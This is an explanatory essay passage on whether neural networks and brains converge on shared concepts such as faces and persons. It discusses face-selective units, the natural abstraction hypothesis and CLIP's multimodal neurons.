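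Philosophers also question what the shared representation represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a correlation between a model's activity and some property doesn't settle what the activity represents. For example, a unit that responds to faces and, less strongly, to round objects might represent faces and sometimes respond in error, or it might correctly represent "round thing with dark spots". A localizer can't show which description is right, but looking at what the rest of the network does with the unit's output might.

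The most direct study of convergence on faces predates this debate. In *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups*, Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues (2019) recorded from 96 face-selective sites in the brains of 33 patients with implanted electrodes. They compared how responses differed from face to face at these sites and in a network trained to identify people. The differences at the brain sites matched those in the network's middle layers. A network trained to name objects showed a similar match, but one with random weights showed almost none.

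Grossman and colleagues compare this convergence to the evolution of wings in insects, birds and bats. They argue that a solution reached by very different systems is probably important for the task, and that this inference gets stronger the more the systems differ. However, the match they found weakened when the network was shown the same people from another angle, so the shared structure represented how the faces looked, not who the people were.

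### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a more ambitious idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, so that a wide range of learners will find roughly the same ones. The reasoning starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. If $X$ is the full detail of one part of the world and $Y$ is something distant, a good abstraction is a short summary $f(X)$ that keeps everything in $X$ that helps to predict $Y$:

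$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

To predict from the pixels of a head that there is a body below it, and roughly how large the body is and which way it faces, a learner has to detect the face, its size and its orientation. The position of each eyelash adds almost nothing to the prediction. Training a network to match different crops of the same picture rewards it for extracting similar information.

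Wentworth argues that if the hypothesis is true, advanced AI systems will probably form many of the concepts that people use, which would make it easier to give them goals in human terms. Face-selective units are modest evidence that AI systems form such concepts. Networks with different designs and training tasks have developed units for faces, a category that people also recognise, without being given labels for it. Their designs alone don't explain this, because untrained networks lack robust face-selective units.

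The learners in this evidence are less independent than they look, because the networks all learned from pictures that people chose to take. Monkeys did not learn from such pictures, but they too developed normal face patches only if they saw faces. At most, faces seem to be a natural category for learners that see many of them.

A stronger test would use pictures that no photographer framed. Automatic wildlife cameras, for instance, record whatever walks past, from the side or from behind as often as from the front. If networks trained on such footage developed units for animals' faces rather than for whole animals or for legs, this would suggest that faces stand out even when no photographer chose the view. Researchers also need tests that could show the hypothesis is wrong. If they test only for concepts they already have, they will find some shared concepts and miss any that networks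 share with each other but not with people.

### From a face to a person

Even a perfect face detector would lack most of the concept of a person, which includes knowing that someone stays the same person when they turn around, grow old or leave the room, and that a name refers to them. Finding face-selective units with photographs is not evidence that a network has any of this knowledge.

The nearest evidence comes from CLIP, a network trained to match internet pictures with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and co-workers found CLIP units that each responded to a particular public figure in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. One unit responded to Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of the character and to the word "spider". Skin colour or the layout of two eyes above a mouth can't explain a response to a written word,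 so responding to one is a far harder test of generality than responding to a second set of face photographs.

They also respond to things associated with a person, not only to the person. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to campaign hats and to people connected with Trump. Written words can also override the rest of the picture. When Goh and colleagues stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod.

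More importantly, captions in CLIP's training data link faces to names, and the training rewards the network for learning those links. These units therefore show what a network can learn from pictures and human language together, but they are little evidence of whether a network trained on images alone would learn to connect faces with particular people.

*Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (2025) compared a network that learned with language to a closely matched one that learned from pictures alone. Language increased the number of category-selective units but made each less selective, which may be because words connect a category to many related things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work on visual features that language models use for both drawings made of typed characters and drawings written as code, so CLIP isn't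 the only model that links different forms of the same thing.

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a language model that helps produce the word "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, so it tracks the name they share. A unit that represented a person would respond to the same individual under a stage name or nickname and ignore a namesake. Researchers could apply this stricter test to CLIP's person units, using photographs and written names of people who share a name and of people who have used several.
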